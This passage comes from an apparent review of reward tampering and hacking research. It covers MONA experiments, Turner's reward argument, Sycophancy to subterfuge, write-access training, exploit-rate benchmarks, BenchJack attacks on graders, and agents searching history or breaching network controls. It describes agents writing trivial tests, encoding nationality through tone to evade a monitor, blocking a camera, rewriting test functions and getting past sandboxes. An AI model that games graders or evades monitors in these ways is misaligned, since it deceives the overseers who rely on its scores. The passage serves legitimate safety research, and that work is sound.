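In the first experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests from a description of the problem, then wrote a program. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but wasn't told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length, so the agent was in effect writing part of its own reward function. Separate tests, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked.

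After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, so the agent's program could pass by returning its input unchanged. Later the agent moved on to programs that always returned the same constant. It earned high reward but scored low on the separate tests. The MONA agent received the same kinds of feedback, earned less reward and wrote better programs. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

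In an invented example, the score for the tests counts one tenth as much as the score for the program. After weighting, thorough tests earn 0.09 and the agent's honest program then earns 0.80, while trivial tests earn 0.08 and a trivial program earns 1. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favors the trivial tests, with a total of 1.08 against 0.89. MONA favors the thorough tests because it counts only the test score at the first step.

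The example also shows that MONA depends on the approval to discourage trivial tests, since MONA itself only removes the incentive to write them. If trivial tests had earned 0.09 too, training would have favored neither kind of test. Filan (2025) raised this with David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, in episode 43 of the podcast AXRP. Lindner thought the scoring model probably favored more comprehensive tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and said the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Lindner considers this preference realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests odd.

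Agents still sometimes hacked the reward within a single step by writing programs that listed the expected output for each test. The researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this.

### Loan decisions and a blocked camera

The second experiment used artificial loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision and their cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent first summarized the application, and a monitor penalized it if the summary referred to nationality. The agent then made the decision from the summary alone. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

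The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalize. When the researchers changed nothing but the nationality on each application, only the ordinary agent's score fell sharply. That agent had been signaling nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for one group than for the other. The incentive is the same as in reward tampering, because the hint in the summary leads to reward only at the decision, though evading a monitor isn't quite tampering.

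The monitor did not cause the agent to hide nationality. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld with a clear case of input tampering. On a 4 × 4 board, the agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver one box. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both boxes and earn almost 2.

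For the approval signal, the researchers worked out the best policy under a reward that gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further box. They then rated each action by how well that policy would do from the resulting position. Blocking the camera gets no credit because a policy that stops at one box does not benefit from a blocked camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents from the original team's released data. Ordinary training produced an agent that hacked in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

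### Noisy approval and longer horizons

Overseers make mistakes, so the researchers added random errors to the approval in the gridworld. They also varied the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the agent optimizes. A horizon of 1 is MONA, and a horizon of 50, which covers the whole episode, is ordinary reinforcement learning.

With accurate approval, the agent did well at a horizon of 1 and began to hack once the horizon was long enough to connect blocking the camera with the second box. With noisy approval, an agent with a very short horizon often failed at the task, as expected when a step toward the goal and a step away from it differ in value by only about 0.02. A longer horizon helped because the agent could then take the real reward for a box into account. Even with large errors in approval, some horizons gave good performance and no hacking, though the range narrowed as the errors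 grew. Lindner recalled a workable range of about 5 to 15 steps.

In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. Outside a gridworld, a designer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and has to use a low estimate.

Random error is also a mild test. Lindner told Filan that systematic bias could be worse if it led an overseer to regularly approve of the first steps of a hack. Lindner doubts that overseers have such a bias but calls the question open.

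There is no general proof that a short horizon rules out long hacks. One obstacle is that looking further ahead doesn't always change behavior in a consistent direction. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Similarly, the first part of a hack might look good for some unrelated reason, and the agent would then need only a short horizon to finish it. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than a search for hacks. They add that a model might pursue a multi-step hack for reasons that this training never rewarded.

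### When approval depends on outcomes

Basing approval on observed results, to make up for an overseer who forecasts badly, can bring back the multi-step hack even when training is myopic. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the score of that decision as approval for the summary. The agent learned to convey nationality through its tone, which swayed the frozen copy, so the copy carried out the second step of the hack.

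They expect safety to decline as approval comes to depend more on outcomes. The table runs from the safest source to the least safe.

| Source of approval | Multi-step hacks that could earn approval |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines finishing the task personally | Only those whose first step looks helpful to the overseer |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | The same, with more room for plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
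| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Those the forecaster foresees but the overseer doesn't recognize |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | Those the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any that work in the simulator |
| The real outcome | Any, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

A prediction market on the loan task would go wrong if traders noticed the hint in the summary and bet on a high score, because the overseer would see only the favorable price and approve.

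MONA therefore conflicts with Liang and colleagues' method of showing customers simulated purchases. A false claim about a television is a single-step hack, and showing the outcome of the purchase is a good way to expose it. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to address single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers AI assistance, because feedback from outcomes makes multi-step hacks possible again.

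An overseer who tries to predict outcomes may also approve the first step of a bad plan. Filan raised this problem with Lindner, citing an objection to myopic training that the researcher Richard Ngo made in 2020. Suppose an AI system is writing a book, and an overseer approves the first paragraph after correctly predicting that the book will sell. If the book will sell because it is effective propaganda, the overseer has rewarded the start of a bad plan. Lindner conceded that a policy like this could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The overseer would have to foresee the good result without noticing the harmful way the AI would achieve it, and Lindner could think of few realistic cases.

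Filan suggested that delegation makes approval hard to design. If an agent founds a company or launches another program, an overseer may be able to tell what goal the company or program will pursue and that it will succeed, but not how. Lindner agreed that this was a difficulty and had no general answer. The objection seems strongest for agents that often delegate to other agents.

### The cost, and when to pay it

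A MONA agent doesn't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, even excellent ones. Farquhar and colleagues' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it looked like a mistake to top players, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance.

The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because the overseer only has to recognize a good action, not invent it. Filan pointed out that Lee and the commentators took move 37 seriously once they saw it, and proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to measure how far it could surpass its overseer. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

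Farquhar and colleagues proved that if approval equals the value of each state under an expert's policy, a perfectly optimized MONA agent gets at least as much reward as the expert. If the expert is optimal under the implemented reward function, so is the agent. But when that function is flawed, its optimal policy may be a hack, and approval based on that policy would train the agent to hack too. In Camera Dropbox, the approval was safe because it came from a policy that followed the intended reward.

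For the systems of early 2025, MONA's designers recommended closer monitoring and fixing hacks as they appeared, rather than MONA. They expect this to stop working once agents can find hacks that people can't detect. In their example, an agent trained to make money learns to send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If developers train the agent against the scanner in the ordinary way, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would have no incentive to do this, because compressing the code doesn't look any more useful to the overseer. They suggest using MONA earlier where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

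The designer also has to choose the size of a step. Lindner advises making it as large as possible without letting the model do catastrophic harm, or set up an irreversible plan, within one step. For a research agent, this might mean rating its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. Training a chatbot on human ratings of single replies is already close to MONA.

### Follow-up work

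Heath's experiment appears to be the only published one that builds directly on MONA. It replaced the computed approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from two small classifiers, one that predicted intended behavior and one that predicted hacking. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to hack, so the result provides little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

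Tests on realistic work are also missing. No published study appears to have used MONA to train a coding agent on long tasks and compared its performance with an ordinarily trained agent's. Lindner said the team started with more complex coding tasks, but the agents of the time explored too poorly for any reinforcement learning to succeed. Lindner expected this to be much easier by 2025. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists MONA among the remedies for agents that work over many steps. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy and leaves hacking over several turns to future work.

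## The case that the training objective does not settle what the model wants

MONA and decoupled approval both change which behavior training rewards. A causal influence diagram can show what an agent would gain from tampering if it pursued the new objective optimally. But the trained policy that developers deploy may pursue something else, because its behavior comes from what earned reward in the situations it met during training and from what it had learned before then.

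Some researchers conclude that a designer can't tell from the objective alone whether a model will tamper. A model may ignore a way of tampering that would serve its objective because it never tried it in training. Another may tamper even though its present objective gives it no reason to, because it learned elsewhere to seek reward.

### A limit that the designers acknowledge

Everitt and Hutter, who developed the incentive analyses, accept that this gap exists. They describe it using terms from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which outer alignment concerns whether the training process aims at the right thing and inner alignment concerns whether the learned model does. They say their work deals only with outer alignment. They also expect the instrumental goals in their diagrams to matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them.

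Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar point about MONA. If developers succeed in giving a model a stable character, that character may lead it to favor a multi-step hack that its reward never encouraged. Training on one step at a time also doesn't guarantee that the model looks only one step ahead. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs.

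A model can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues an undesired goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones later.

*Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the metric that shapes an agent during training from the goals it acts on afterwards. If training ends before deployment, only those goals still guide the agent. A deployed model whose parameters are fixed gets no reinforcement from fooling a grader, so if it fools one anyway, the cause must be its instructions or what it learned earlier.

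### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained with reinforcement learning. His argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models.

In a policy-gradient update, the reward is a multiplier that sets how far to move the parameters toward repeating an action. The network doesn't have to receive this number as an input, predict it or represent it. According to Turner, reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, and these don't have to include any thought about reward.

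Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognize trash, pick it up and carry it to the can. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. An agent that maximized reward would press it. But Turner's robot has learned to care about trash, and pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of picking up trash. If the robot can foresee this, it has a reason not to press the button.

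The realistic agent in the 2016 chess example refused to rewrite its utility function for the same reason, and the robot has the same drawback. Quintin Pope, whose discussions with Turner led to the argument, remarked that such an AI would probably still want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. A robot that hides the button from its trainer is tampering with the reward process even though it doesn't care about reward. So if Turner's argument is right, the robot has no motive to tamper for the sake of reward, but it still has a motive to tamper to protect its values.

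One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanied reward. If the trainer presses the reward button only when the robot puts trash in the can, a robot that values the button press and a robot that values a clean floor get the same reward.

Theorems that guarantee an algorithm will find the policy with the most reward typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, as Langlois and Everitt's result for Q-learning does. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

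*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner, reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner and Gwern are partly describing different agents. The standard agent in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld chooses actions by predicting future reward, so the objective is part of the program that makes its decisions. Current-reward-function optimization changes that program directly. Decoupled approval and MONA change only the updates to a policy, so the gap between the objective and the model's goals is wider for them.

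Turner has since withdrawn the 2022 argument's assumption that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, when its main goals take shape. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen reward-seeking thoughts that the model already has. Turner now considers reward-seeking models more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one by itself.

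Turner also proposes testing a model by giving it clear choices between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward. A model that reliably takes the reward counts as a reward optimizer, regardless of its internal workings. The experiments below don't offer that choice, so they are better evidence of what models do than of why they do it.

### How a policy can differ in either direction

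The update rule from the two-action example of decoupled feedback makes both kinds of mismatch precise. If p is the probability of tampering, the average update is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between tampering and not tampering. The training setup determines that difference, while p depends on what the model has learned so far.

If the model never tampers, p and the update are both 0, no matter how much reward the model would get by tampering. A strong incentive in the diagram then has no effect on the policy.

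If a designer removes the incentive by making tampering and not tampering earn exactly the same reward, the difference is 0 and the average update is again 0. A model that already had a habit of tampering therefore keeps it. Training removes the habit only if tampering earns less than the alternative. In Camera Dropbox, MONA did train an agent out of blocking the camera, but there the detour to block it took extra time and reduced the agent's approval.

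A real network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on one task can raise or lower p on another. A model might then learn to tamper without ever getting a reward for it.

### Tampering learned from milder cheating

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested this possibility by training a language model on a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished tasks look finished. The researchers then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including the part that computed its reward. They never trained it in this last environment.

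The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of those it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is probably below 0.003%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Adding the usual harmlessness training made no significant difference to the rate of tampering. Training the model not to flatter users reduced the rate substantially, although this training didn't involve reward functions. Even after that, the model tampered more often than the one never trained on the curriculum.

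The researchers made tampering easier to think of by telling the models that they were in training and giving them a hidden scratchpad for making plans. Anthropic drew no conclusion about how the commercial models of the time would behave in realistic settings. Turner takes the low rate of tampering as support for the 2022 argument, since the model nearly always left its reward function alone even after training that rewarded cheating.

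In the review by Uuk and colleagues, three reviewers rated the study on whether it measures the right thing, whether it covers the whole phenomenon and whether its results would carry over to real use. They marked it "proceed with caution" on all three. Their main complaint is that the curriculum was artificial, so the study can't show whether the same progression would occur in ordinary training. They read the low rate as a sign that models seldom make this leap unprompted, but not that they are unable to.

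This and a second study, of reasoning models that gamed their task, led them to call reward hacking "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of reward hacking. They stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so the verdict doesn't cover later experiments.

One of those later studies, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), bears directly on the complaint about artificial training because it examined reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training developers use for models they release. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) summarize the study as finding that reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment, in which misconduct spreads beyond the tasks where the model learned to hack. They list it among several studies in which gaming a score grew into broader misalignment, including deceptive or concealed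 behavior.

If hacking spreads like this, a barrier around one grader protects that grader's scores and may also keep the model from learning a habit it would carry into other environments. By the same reasoning, removing the incentive in one training environment doesn't undo what the model has learned in others.

### Write access during training

Wu and Tang tested the effect of access more directly. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In one of two conditions, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so. After training, they gave all the models write access to that function and measured how often each one hacked. They measured real problem-solving separately, without write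 access.

| Model | Access during training | Hack rate when given access afterwards | Problems solved without access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | no | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | no | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Each pair of models faced the same final test with the same opportunity to cheat. A causal influence diagram of that test would be identical for both models, so the difference in their behavior must come from training. This is good evidence that a policy can leave a tampering route unused even when it would be useful, and that restricting access during training can have benefits after the restriction ends. The models were small and trained for only 200 steps, so the habit of honest work may not have been firmly established.

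From the first step, the models with access tried to rewrite the tests in many of their answers, but they put in real checks that their own programs then failed. After about 10 steps they mostly gave up on this and tried to solve the problems, but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

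These early attempts make the comparison in the table harder to interpret, because both models were inclined to rewrite tests before training had rewarded it. The models trained without access may have lost that inclination, or they may never have learned to rewrite tests successfully.

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of motive inside the models. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they expressed an idea such as taking a shortcut, and used the average difference in the model's internal activity as a measure of that idea. The shortcut measure distinguished hacking answers from others almost perfectly, scoring 97 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Similar measures for deception and awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less closely. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking.

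That reading may be too generous. One of their shortcut sentences describes maximizing a score by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and another describes scoring well by including the keywords an evaluator checks for. A measure built from such sentences could reflect a desire for a high score as easily as a preference for less work, so the result doesn't show whether the models had become reward optimizers in Turner's sense.

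### Locking in whatever pays first

Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in some of their text gridworlds. The training gridworlds involve reward gaming rather than tampering, but the results show how much depends on what a model tries first.

Before training, the models did badly in Boat Race by every measure. After training, they stepped back and forth over one arrow tile. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters received a reward of about 22, while the hidden score that tracks laps stayed near 0. Çağatan and Zhao say the models never tried completing laps during training, so there was no better behavior for training to strengthen.

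Lack of exploration may not be the whole explanation. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps without this training, received an average reward of only 24. The two strategies receive nearly the same reward, so even a model that had tried both might have stayed with the one it learned first.

In another environment, Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile whether or not the supervisor is there. Çağatan and Zhao added a prompt that encouraged the model to explore and to question the obvious move. The model explored more at first but still settled on the shortcut after finding it.

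The same mechanism can also favor honest work. When Wu and Tang switched to easier programming problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough of them to keep earning reward and never went back to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and did go back. Both models still had write access, and a successful hack still earned the full reward.

Good behavior can also come from a misunderstanding. In Safe Interruptibility, a tile on the agent's route may shut it down, and the designers want the agent to accept this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score by walking straight onto the tile. Its reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect, and after the shutdown it concluded that it must have picked the item up. Someone who saw only the score would credit the model with accepting interruption, but a model that read the map correctly might try to avoid the tile.

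### What the objective still decides

Defenders of incentive analysis can reply that the objective determines whether training strengthens or weakens a behavior once it occurs. So although the diagram doesn't show whether a model will ever try to tamper, it helps predict whether training would reinforce tampering if the model tried it.

The MONA experiments support this reply. Farquhar and colleagues checked whether their MONA agents had ever come across the multi-step hacks, and found that agents under both kinds of training tried them but only ordinary training reinforced them. In the loan experiment, the ordinary agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination between its two steps, then moved on to one that needed more coordination and earned more reward. The agent's early behavior predicted the outcome of training poorly, and the incentive predicted it better.

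In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models likewise gave up a hack that earned no reward, then returned to hacking with one that did. The fewer correct solutions the researchers let contribute to each update, the sooner this happened. This fits the update rule above, in which the reward for tampering matters only relative to the reward for the alternative.

The reply is weakest for rare behavior. At a tampering rate of 50%, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At the rate Anthropic found, it is about 0.0014, so the same difference in reward changes the policy roughly 180 times more slowly. A model that starts with a rare habit of tampering could therefore still have it after a lot of training under a well-designed objective.

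A designer who has removed the incentive still needs to test the trained model, but tests can also miss rare tampering. If a model tampers in 0.14% of episodes, a test of 500 episodes has about an even chance of finding no tampering.

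## Do access restrictions hold as agents become more capable?

A behavior too rare to appear in 500 test episodes can still appear in training, where an agent may work through hundreds of thousands. An access restriction has to hold in all of them, and it has to keep holding when developers replace the agent with a more capable one. Everitt and Hutter expect isolation to fail eventually as agents improve. In the 2026 experiments, graders that shared an environment with the agent were easy to break and hard to repair, while some that were more separate from the agent did much better.

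### The barrier becomes a target

The simple diagram of an access restriction has no arrow from the agent's action to the reward function, which amounts to assuming a perfect barrier. Real barriers consist of file permissions, network rules and other software, and an agent may be able to affect those too. A more accurate diagram includes the barrier as a variable:

action → barrier → reward function → reward.

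This diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both the barrier and the reward function behind it, according to the path test of Everitt and colleagues. The restriction therefore leaves the incentive to tamper in place, though the agent must get past the barrier before it can tamper.

This incentive is stronger when the barrier is easier to get past and when the agent is less likely to complete the task honestly. Let h be the chance that the agent completes a task honestly and q the chance that an attempt to get past the barrier succeeds, with a reward of 1 for either. If a failed attempt carries no penalty and the agent can still do the task afterwards, trying the barrier first raises its expected reward from h to q + (1 − q)h, a gain of q(1 − h). The gain is positive unless the barrier is perfect or the agent always succeeds honestly. If q is 0.01, the gain is 0.001 on a task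 the agent solves 90% of the time and 0.009 on one it solves 10% of the time.

A more capable agent probably has a higher q. It also has a higher h on the same tasks, which makes tampering less worthwhile, but developers tend to give more capable agents harder tasks. Developers could also penalize failed tampering attempts, but only those they detect, and the agent in REALab learned to evade its tampering detector.

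An agent doesn't need to understand a barrier to get past it, because trial and error can find a sequence of actions that works. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether acting on an incentive to tamper with reward takes advanced causal reasoning, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

### One success among many attempts

Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a gap in the access restrictions. The chance that at least one of 100,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%. If a more capable agent is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, the chance rises to about 63%. Letting the weaker agent make ten times as many attempts has the same effect.

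Even one success in 100,000 can matter, because training reinforces whatever earned the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm for training language models, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A rare breach therefore has the most effect on tasks the agent can't yet do, where its other answers fail. Suppose one of eight answers passes by tampering and scores 1, while the other seven fail and score 0. The average is 1/8, so the tampering answer scores 7/8 above it and training strongly favors it. If the other seven had passed honestly, all eight would have scored 1 and the update would have favored none of them.

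Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used this algorithm to train four open-weight models on hard programming problems. The grader was exploitable because it ran in the same place as the submitted code. The models learned of three ways to make it report a false pass, either from the prompt or, in a second setup, only from documents in earlier training. A stricter grader that was not vulnerable to these methods checked the same programs but did not affect the reward.

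All four models tampered with the reward in both setups. Their pass rates under the leaky grader rose above those under the strict one, and in the second setup the known tricks accounted for most of the gap. Forbidding the tricks in the prompt delayed and reduced the tampering but did not prevent it.

The tampering also spread to models that had not had this training. Hu and colleagues gave them ten passing programs written by one of the tampering models, as examples for solving other problems. Claude Opus 4.7 then used the trick in 85% of its own programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, while GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.4%. GPT-5.5 is a strong model, so its low rate is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. But the other two results show that much more capable models can learn to exploit a gap that a small model found.

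Attempts are therefore not independent, contrary to the assumption behind the calculation. Agents can reuse an earlier success, which makes later breaches far more likely than the calculation suggests. But assuming independence can also exaggerate the danger. An average chance of one in a million might mean that every barrier has a tiny weakness. It might also mean that 1% of barriers have a gap, which each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of finding, and the other 99% have none. In that case, 100,000 attempts on a barrier will almost certainly find a gap if there is one, so the overall chance of a breach is about 1%. An agent ten times better at finding gaps would still have about a 1% chance, because the other 99% of barriers have no gap.

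Much of the disagreement about access restrictions comes down to which of these descriptions fits a well-built barrier.

### Thirteen models with shortcuts in reach

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measures how often agents take improper shortcuts when an honest solution is available, and how far tighter restrictions reduce this. The tasks were processing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a damaged dataset. Agents had a command line, Python, and 15 minutes per task, but no network access. The prompt did not mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputed the correct answers, and a separate rule-based check searched each run's logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

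| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with exploits | Runs with exploits, harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
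| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Capability alone doesn't explain these rates. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and used no exploits on the standard versions, while OpenAI's o3 solved almost as many and used exploits in 11.8% of runs. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero's later training used only reinforcement learning, and its exploit rate was more than 20 times DeepSeek-V3's. Because all of their later training differed, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the gap.

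The harder variants had more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but offered the same openings for exploits. A successful honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models exploited more on these variants, although the increase for any one model that started near zero could be due to chance. The pattern fits the formula q(1 − h), in which shortcuts become more attractive when honest success gets harder and the openings stay the same. A developer who tests a barrier only on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often agents will try to get around it on hard ones.

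The hardened version of the benchmark combined four measures. It removed files the agent didn't need, varied intermediate outputs so that agents could not easily forge them, verified each step, and protected the grader while making it reject badly formed submissions. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success was 83.2% before and 82.8% after, a difference well within chance. No single measure brought the rate below 3.8%. (The plain average of the standard rates in the table is about 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably comes from a different mix of tasks.)

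For these agents, ordinary engineering removed most of the problem with no visible downside. But the newest agents date from 2025, and none had trained against the hardened version. Most of the exploits were also not tampering in the strict sense. Only 19% changed the grading code or its settings, while 31% forged or skipped steps, some in ways close to input tampering, and 24% used leaked information. According to the paper, hardening will probably bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluation design improves too.

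### Graders under deliberate attack

Having a capable agent try to break a barrier is a better test of its strength. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to do this to benchmarks. The agent works out how a benchmark calculates its scores, looks for flaws, and builds an exploit that a model could carry out during a normal evaluation. In the audit mentioned earlier, BenchJack found 219 flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks.

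Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks, which stopped nearly all the original exploits from working. But when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. It still broke SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench easily. SWE-bench Verified relies on test results that the agent's code can alter, and Terminal-Bench runs the agent and the grader in the same environment. Wang and colleagues regard these as design choices that a patch can't undo.

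The four benchmarks that responded to patching had stronger isolation and accepted results only in a fixed format. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the exploitable share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit, so a better attacker might still find one.

The graders that Zeng and colleagues moved into separate sandboxes came from Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks that patching had failed to secure. The table shows how the per-attempt success rate of Claude Opus 5, the strongest attacker, changed over 15 rounds of repairs by the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

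| Stage | Attacker can't read the grader's code | Attacker can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original, shared environment | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment, no repairs | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The difference between the last two columns suggests that much of the protection depends on secrecy. An agent in training usually can't read the grader's code, but it sees how the grader scores thousands of attempts and may learn from those scores much of what the code would reveal. Repairs also became less effective, with the first two rounds lowering the rate in the last column by 19 points and the last five lowering it by 4.

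These rates do not separate tampering from reward gaming. An attacker could succeed by submitting files that interfered with the grader or by submitting work that passed a weak test, and only the first is a failure of the barrier. The graders also still computed their verdicts in the environment where the agent's code ran, which SplitBench avoids.

### When nobody asks for an attack

Zeng and colleagues instructed their agents to cheat, as did BenchJack. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, instead gave nine models ordinary tasks, which were bug fixes and small changes in three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM). Gui picked 20 tasks hard enough that a model might try to cheat, and ran each model three times on each task. The models had to produce a plan or a proposed fix, and could read the code but not change it. They had no network access, and Gui had removed every later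 version of the code from the project's history, so they could not look up the official fix.

Nearly every model looked for the fix anyway. They typically began with honest work and turned to the project's history when they got stuck. Some went on to search the raw storage beneath that history and then the rest of the computer. One DeepSeek model reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be stored somewhere. Attempts were more common on the harder tasks, and the two tasks with no attempts were among the easiest. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which made only one search that matched Gui's list, in a task about a build failure, where Gui considers such a search normal engineering.

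The barrier held against all of this. But Gui's experiment tested whether models could find an answer, not whether they could alter a grader, and the models had no permission to change anything. It also used few tasks, which were chosen to provoke the behavior.

Gui argues that models learned to search for the answer as a shortcut, in training environments where it could be found. That is plausible and would fit the results of Hu and colleagues, but Gui did not compare models trained with and without such leaks. A model might also have learned from human programmers that checking for an existing fix is sensible. Whatever the cause, an effective barrier doesn't stop these agents from looking for a gap, so if one opens later, an agent is likely to be searching for it already.

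In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past network controls and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, while looking for material related to their tasks, according to OpenAI's technical report as summarized by Houlamy and colleagues.

### Agents that edit their own scaffolding

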